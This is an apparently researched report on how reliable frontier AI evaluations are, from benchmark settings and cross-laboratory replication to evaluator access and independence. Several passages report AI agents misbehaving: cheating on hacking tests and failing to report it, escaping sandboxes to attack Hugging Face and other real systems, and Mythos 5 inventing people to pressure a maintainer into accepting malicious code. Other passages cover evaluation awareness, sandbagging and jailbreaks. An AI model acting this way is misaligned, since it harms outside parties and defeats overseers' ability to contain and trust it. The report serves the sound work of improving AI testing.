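The choice of benchmark affected scores most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of InterCode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts. Other changes had smaller effects than the testers expected. Two alternative prompts, which told the agents to reason in steps, lowered Model E's InterCode score to about 62%, and one of them lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. But when the testers used a statistical model to separate the effects of the settings, neither the prompts nor the removal of the Python tool had a significant effect. Agents without the tool ran Python from the command line instead, which raised Model E's token use on InterCode about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold. Under a tighter token limit, removing the tool could therefore have lowered both models' scores.

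Temperature mattered only for Model E, whose average InterCode score fell by 39% between the lowest temperature, 0.55, and the highest, 1.15. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings restricted it to more likely words, while Model E had no such restriction. Seah and colleagues identify Model E as the sensitive one in their detailed results but name Model F in their key findings. UK AISI's summary also names Model F, so a laboratory that relied on it would adjust the wrong model.

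Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, even though Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Model E often used its tokens to repeat a plan that had already failed, while Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. This finding does not support a general rule about token limits, because UK AISI now expects recent models to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A limit that was generous for these two models would hide much of what a newer one can do.

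How testers counted attempts made a large difference. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. So for about half the benchmark, whether a model counts as able to solve a task depends on whether one success is enough. Extra attempts reduced the uncertainty until about the fifth attempt and made little difference after that.

Some of the failures came from faulty tests. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A laboratory with a working connection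 might have got a different score from the same model. Seah and colleagues therefore advise testers to confirm that every task is solvable before treating a failure as evidence about the model.

### One set of tasks, two laboratories

In a separate exercise, South Korea and Singapore agreed on the tasks and marking criteria, but each country's institute built its own test environment to see whether the findings would hold in both. They tested whether agents would leak sensitive data while doing routine office and customer service work, with no attacker involved.

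In the first round, described in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the best of three models did everything correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding, then refined the tests and repeated the exercise with new models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round. Each institute contributed six scenarios and ran all twelve, ten times per model. In one of Singapore's scenarios, an agent has to send everyone a summary of a meeting with another company, but the notes also mention that the agent's own company might sue the other one. The agent should tell only its colleagues about the possible lawsuit.

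The table shows how often each of the three models met all the criteria on Singapore's six scenarios.

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's runs | Fully correct, Korea's runs | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| C | 50% | 43% | 55% | 48% |

Both laboratories found Model B far ahead on safety, and their safety figures for each model differed by no more than 8 points. But their results on ability conflicted, with Model B completing the most runs without error in Singapore and the fewest in Korea. It was both fully correct and fully safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. With 60 runs on each side, that 23-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. On Korea's six scenarios, however, the two laboratories' rates of fully correct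 and fully safe runs were within 5 points of each other for every model.

Several differences between the laboratories could explain the gap. Singapore gave its agents local copies of the tools, while Korea connected some of its agents to live services. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, which are different units. In both countries, another model played the human user. Singapore's scaffold alternated between agent and user automatically, while Korea's agents had to call on the user when they needed it. Because all of these differed at once, the results can't show which one mattered. The simulated user also introduced errors. In one run, an agent said it could not find a flight booking, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number and flight times.

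Grading went much better than in the Network's third exercise. The institutes wrote between 5 and 15 narrow yes-or-no criteria for each task. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it contained sensitive information. Baek and colleagues found that, in the samples people checked, the AI grader agreed with the human reviewers on 95.6% of criteria in Korea's runs and 99.3% in Singapore's. For whole runs, agreement in Singapore's sample was lower, at 91.7%, because each run had about 11 criteria and a dispute over any of them counted as a disagreement about the run. The whole-run figure is the fairer comparison with the third exercise, in which AI graders agreed with humans on between 59% and 85% of cases, though the tasks and models were different.

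The AI grader also checked what agents did, as well as what they claimed to have done. In one run, an agent told a customer about secret risk flags on the customer's account and then reported that it had kept them private. A grader that read only the report would have passed it. The institutes also counted how often an agent didn't get far enough to leak anything, because an agent that fails to send an email can't reveal a password in it. In the first round of Korea's runs, the weakest model didn't get far enough for 82% of the safety checks to apply. The model's safety score of 60% on the remaining checks is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it were more competent.

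If Korea had run Singapore's code, the scores would probably have been closer, but any flaw in the code would have affected both institutes' results. By building separate environments, they found that Model B's lead in safety was robust but its lead in ability was not. A shared baseline is still useful because it helps laboratories find mistakes. Before governments act on a result, though, it would be wise for a second laboratory to repeat the test in its own environment.

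### The Network's guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance on best practice, and its members met in Seoul. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is meant for evaluators from outside the organizations that develop the models. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

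Before they start, testers should write down what they want to measure and why the chosen test measures it. They should grade every model the same way. To see how models respond to a particular prompt, they should also use the same prompts and settings for each one. But to find out what each model can do at its best, they should adapt the prompt to the model. When they test for dangerous abilities, putting equal effort into each model matters more for a fair comparison than using the same wording.

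A tester who keeps adapting the prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on those questions. To prevent this, the members suggest splitting the questions into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, which testers should not look at until the tuning is over. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. Keeping a quarter of 156 tasks leaves 39, and at a pass rate of 46% the 95% margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 16. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, and if the test is large enough, evaluators can keep a bigger share for the final score.

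Other laboratories should be able to repeat the test. Evaluators should therefore record:

- the exact version of the model and the company that ran it
- the prompts, temperature and amount of reasoning allowed
- the number of attempts and the method of combining them
- whether safeguards were on or off
- full logs of the model's answers and the AI grader's decisions.

Results can depend on which company runs the model, because providers can set different limits on input length or use a compressed version that performs worse. Answers can vary even with every setting fixed and the temperature at zero. The members also want evaluators to check a sample of the AI grader's decisions against human ones, report margins of error, and look for cheating by the model, such as searching for answers online. Evaluators should also report any remark in the output that the model may be in a test.

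If the testers in the earlier exercises had followed this advice, they would have avoided or noticed some of the problems. But the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing sets of questions, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and behaviour, as well as the interpretation of results. The Korean and Singaporean laboratories got such different scores on agent tests, which also include the hacking tests that worry governments most. UK AISI says the Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. The members also leave open what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute suggests working out which decision the test should inform, and starting with quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

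### Standards and reporting templates

The Network's guidance is voluntary. Formal standards can carry more weight, because outside inspectors can check whether a laboratory meets them. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, jointly publish ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories. It requires laboratories to validate their methods, estimate their measurement uncertainty and, where possible, compare their results with those of other laboratories. In other fields, countries already rely on it when they accept one another's test results. A laboratory that tests AI models could apply the same principles, but the standard does not specify which hacking tasks to use or how many tokens to allow. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard specific to AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certificate under it shows that a company has a process for handling risks, but does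 not show how a particular model scored.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the problem more directly. As the Network's guidance notes, it requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the score holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the score again). Model B's score for ability on Singapore's scenarios would need more work to meet that standard, since a second competent laboratory did not reproduce it.

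Reporting templates address the simpler problem that readers often can't tell what a tester did. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a template for describing chemical and biological tests in model reports. Developers who use it explain which threat a test represents, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the score compares with a human baseline. The baseline is especially helpful to a government because a score of 60% on questions about viruses is alarming if specialists score 40%, but much less so if they score 90%.

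Full reporting can be dangerous in these fields because published questions could help someone build a weapon, and future models might learn the answers from them. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding sensitive data and ways around safeguards. Evaluators can still publish the number of questions, the grading method and the margin of error without revealing the questions. If two laboratories publish these details, readers can at least see when their scores are not comparable.

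### One tester, many models

One team can also test every model to avoid differences between laboratories, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they compared Kimi K3 with American models. Suppose a tester runs the same scenarios on several models and finds that one company's newest model cheats in 5% of runs, while a smaller model from the same company cheats in 40%.

Both figures come from one tester, so differences between laboratories can't explain the gap. The gap would be harder to see in separate model reports if the company had used different tests for each model. A government that asked for only one result per company would miss it.

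The rates would still depend on the tester's choice of scenarios, so a 5% rate would not mean that the newest model cheats in 5% of ordinary tasks. Small gaps between models could also change with different scenarios. And if the tester's set-up suited some models better than others, every comparison would share that bias. A government institute could check for this as Korea and Singapore did, by running the same scenarios in its own environment and seeing which gaps remain.

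## How often do the tests miss or misjudge a danger?

Two laboratories can agree on a score and still both miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist. Nobody knows how often either error happens with frontier models, because counting these errors would require knowing independently which models are dangerous. Researchers can measure a miss rate only for problems they have planted themselves. In December 2025, for example, UK AISI compared ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform, using an auditing game in which one team trains some models to hide an ability and another team tries to identify them. A success rate from the game may not hold for problems that nobody planted.

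### Why tests miss dangers

The most common worry is weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, better scaffolding is still one of the main ways to get more out of a model. A model could also hold back on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that its assessment is limited partly because models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and because relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

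Tests can also miss dangers in updates, because outside testers may not see the new version before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, in July.

Other dangers arise before any pre-release test takes place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that tampers with its successor's training inside the company. A pre-release test would also have missed the model mainly responsible for the hacking of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because it was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

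### Why tests raise false alarms

A model can score high on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others probed the testing software for the answer. If nobody notices, the model gets credit for solving a problem it avoided. Cheating also badly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

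Models often failed to mention their cheating when the institute asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out as well. The institute therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a score, with help from an AI monitor that may also miss some cases. Outside testers seldom have time to do this just before a release.

Cheating attempts didn't become steadily more common as models became more capable. The institute thinks the details of each model's training matter more. But even at the same rate of attempts, a more capable model could distort more scores, because its cheating may be harder to spot.

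Tests can also overstate or understate a danger when the task differs from real use. An undefended practice network makes an attack look easier than it is, while a test without internet access may hide what an attacker with a connection could do. The best evidence on how large the difference can be comes from biology.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Most biology tests of AI are written or computer-based, and AI helps novices a great deal on them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, novices averaged 0.78 with AI and 0.17 with ordinary internet access. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices did about equally well with and without AI.

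Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that help carries over to physical work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no scientific protocols, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

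The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with about 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group, and reached almost every intermediate step at a higher rate. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

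Participants' records suggest why so much of the benefit disappeared. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners may miss errors that an expert would correct. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than from instructions.

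A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model would enable a novice to do the work. A government that treats the score as a measure of laboratory success risks a false alarm. But the trial can't rule out a real danger either, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

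The models tested are also out of date, as developers had released several new generations by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Nobody can run an eight-week trial for every release, so written tests will remain the first check. Occasional laboratory trials could show how much written test scores overstate the help a model gives in practice, and whether that gap is closing.

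Experts may benefit more from a model than beginners, and Anthropic tests for this separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from specialist teams that used Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. However, no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold but asks what number would have crossed it. He also doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

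### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness mostly affects tests of behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives much lower rates for earlier models, with 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits and 1–3% for the models before it. The tests and counting methods differ, so the figures show that suspicion has become more common but not precisely how fast.

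Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test. If every run counts, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3%. But if the model identified 96 of them as possible tests, and its behaviour in those runs doesn't show how it behaves otherwise, only the other four count. At 95% confidence, four runs without misbehaviour are consistent with a true rate as high as 53%.

That is the worst case. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, all 100 runs count, and Anthropic tries to train its models to behave this way. The 96% figure can't show whether that training has succeeded, because it measures how often the thought of a test came up, not what the model did next. For a closer measure, Anthropic's researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then rates whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The judge found that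 it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The online writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's system card gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect of test awareness.

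Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. After Mythos 5 targeted real people during one of UK AISI's tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, not a false alarm, even if the model thought it was playing a game. A model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated could do the same in ordinary use.

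Testers can partly address the problem of models recognising tests. They can make tests more like ordinary work, record how often a model mentions being tested, and compare its behaviour when it does and doesn't. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also look for signs of this awareness that don't appear in what it writes, or alter its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have this access. When it tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it found so much awareness of being tested that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

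*Evaluation Awareness*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends that developers keep models' written reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from it. It also warns that developers now use models to debug their own tests, which could give a badly behaved model a chance to sabotage those tests.

Well-equipped testers can disagree about how to interpret their results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

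### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside systems or people during hacking tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents broke out of their test environment, getting around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their tasks. Redwood Research and METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

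OpenAI had warnings. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity that month. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know its significance, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some kept attacking after they had the correct answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

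*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the outside partner's tests online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). The search had missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

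UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access to see what the models could do with an attacker's tools, so no agent had to escape to get online. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

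Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of 35 runs. But 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't win within the rules. These faults don't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions. On the day the institute published its report, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

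These cases show that dangerous tests need their own containment rules. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen, and reassessed its test designs, including whether agents can solve each task by the intended route. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. UK AISI thinks a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Shared rules should also require testers to warn anyone whose systems an agent has reached, since the victim may be in another country.

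Testing an agent without internet access is safer, but it may miss some of what the agent could do online. A controlled copy of the outside services could make the test somewhat more realistic, though building one takes work, and pausing tests leaves governments without new results. The extra work is still worth it, because a testing body that causes the kind of attack it is looking for would soon lose the trust of other countries.

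### Which results to trust

The strongest evidence comes when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability and people have read the transcript and ruled out cheating. A model's failure to demonstrate the ability is weaker evidence. Hacking tests are good at confirming an ability because a program can check whether the attack worked.

Tests of safeguards can also miss weaknesses, because testers who find no bypass may only have run out of time. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* records that UK AISI's testers got past the protections of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A successful bypass proves that a safeguard can fail, and the time it took is a rough estimate of the effort an equally skilled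 attacker would need.

Written biology tests are good evidence of what a model knows, but they don't reliably show what a beginner could do with it. Laboratory trials measure that, but so far they have been too small and too slow to rule out a worrying effect from a current model.

Good results on behaviour tests are the least reliable. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Bad results deserve more weight. Mythos 5, for example, tried to deceive a real software maintainer on the live internet, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

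## Who should run the tests, and what access do they need?

How much a test result can be trusted also depends on who ran the test and how much of the model they could examine. A developer, an external evaluator and a government institute might all run the same hacking test, but they differ in skill, in access, in how much a bad result would hurt them, and in whether they can make anyone act on it.

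### Developers, external evaluators and governments

Developers know their models best and can test them at any stage, including during training. But they also lose the most from a bad result, and they can overlook things that nobody else is in a position to notice. Anthropic, for example, discovered the gap in its search for hacking incidents only because it had to gather transcripts to share with METR, which had not spotted the gap itself.

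A company can also reorganise its own testers. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. Dividing the work among other groups doesn't necessarily weaken it, but internal testers keep their budgets and access only as long as management allows it.

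External evaluators can compare how several companies work. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But it needs each company's permission, and the companies have also supplied the tokens it uses for testing. If a developer refuses, an evaluator can complain publicly but can't force the developer to allow the tests.

Government institutes have no model to sell, and a legislature can give them powers that no private body has. Few have much power so far. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Anthropic was able to leave UK AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because its job includes checking whether developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

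| Tester | Skill | Access | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest on its own models | Full | Low | Can delay its own release |
| External evaluator | High in its speciality, but few staff | Whatever the developer agrees to | Sells no model, but needs the developer's cooperation | None |
| Government institute | Depends on budget and recruitment | Mostly voluntary so far | Separate from companies, but not from politicians | Depends on national law |

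No single tester is strong on every criterion, so it makes sense to combine them. A government can hold the legal right to have a model tested and leave much of the work to specialists. This already happens informally. METR gives the EU's AI Office technical help, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Hawk, free software for running large numbers of tests, which METR released for users including at least one government unit. Shared software saves effort, though a flaw in it would affect every government that used it.

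### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box.

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. They may also get the model's written reasoning, or a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, which by itself would still count as black-box access. With grey-box access, testers see some of the model's internal workings and can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). With white-box access, they can examine and change all of its internal activity.

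Charnock and colleagues combine these with different amounts of information to define three access levels.

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Some dangers are present; little about those that didn't appear | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do | A large jump in ability |
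| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | The most accurate estimate of risk, including behaviour that prompts don't reveal | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Grey-box access can reveal rare failures that black-box testing is likely to miss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token before it picks one, and a grey-box tester can read those probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question to which it should always answer "no". A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a "yes" (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A grey-box tester can find the 1 in 10,000 chance with a single query. Reading the probabilities is less useful for long answers and for agents, because a model can do the same harmful thing in many different ways.

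Fine-tuning helps testers find out whether a model that refuses questions about a virus could answer them well. If they train it to stop refusing and its answers are still poor, they have better grounds for thinking that it lacks the knowledge. Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can also train it to stop refusing.

White-box access also lets testers look for signs of deception inside the model, or alter its internal activity to bring out behaviour that prompts miss. Without this access, it is hard to support a claim that a model behaves well even when it doesn't suspect a test. Even with it, testers can't prove that a danger is absent, because they may misread what they see or look in the wrong place.

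Information about a model can matter as much as access to it. At the lowest level of disclosure, a developer might only answer yes or no to questions about its internal tests. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. An evaluator with full transcripts could check this itself, and could see whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the test measured it poorly.

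Time is often the scarcest of the three. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most model evaluations, but the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run tests they already have, but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one tested.

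Under the EU's code, developers should also give evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though this is their own interpretation and they note that the standards may change. Their matching would still be a useful default for an international system, because other governments would know from an AL1 label that a clean result is only weak evidence of safety.

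Deeper access also creates security risks. Testers who can read a model's internal values may be able to work out how the company built it and, in extreme cases, reconstruct its parameters. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and ran up charges on it. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses.

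Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably control these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and document rooms on the company's premises. Evaluators can also work through an interface while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. That would let a foreign institute examine a model closely without holding a copy of it.

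### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator can also have plenty of information but no access to the model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's verdict on Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

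Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It also argued that any severe misalignment it had missed was very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic expected its monitoring and other safeguards to limit most kinds of harm.

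METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than their training or the safeguards around them. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

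The reason for the low risk matters because limited ability is a temporary protection. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. If the chances are 2%, 50% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.5%. If a later model has an 80% chance of being able and the other chances stay the same, the risk is 20%. Both models would have the same alignment training and monitoring, so a government told only that the risk was low would have had no warning of the increase.

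Jurkovic and colleagues could find weak steps in Anthropic's argument and compare the public version with the internal one. But they couldn't rerun a test or look for results that Anthropic had left out, because they were working from a document. A review like this is a good way to check whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, but it can do little to establish whether that evidence is accurate and complete.

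The terms also let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten reports and finds serious faults in three. If companies block two of those three reviews, the public sees seven favourable reviews and one critical one, and can't tell that anything is missing.

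METR has since obtained better terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This right mattered immediately because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

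### Evaluators inside the company

METR's better access came with a closer relationship to Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see it and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, which can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

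Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also questions its independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who can't normally audit someone they have lived with or dated.

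METR stands by its conclusions but has been open about how its need for companies' cooperation affects its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR explains that it let companies withdraw silently from a pilot, contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a government deciding which model to worry about would want those comparisons.

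Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack power. Six of them can't stop a release, whereas a bank supervisor can rely on the law when a bank objects. But their work can still be useful, because METR has published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Before the October review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Embedded evaluators are a promising way to gather evidence, provided that somebody else has the authority to act on it.

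Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent evaluator would lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant, by comparison, can check a company's books against settled rules. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

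That conflicts with Anthropic's reasons for secrecy, some of which are sound. A compromise would be to give a second evaluator the same access and have it reach its own conclusion before reading the first evaluator's. If the two disagreed, governments would at least know that the verdict depended on the evaluator.

### The EU's proposed scoring system

The EU is trying to define what makes an evaluator qualified and independent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. The office invited 20 organisations, partly for their experience testing such models, and experts from 19 took part.

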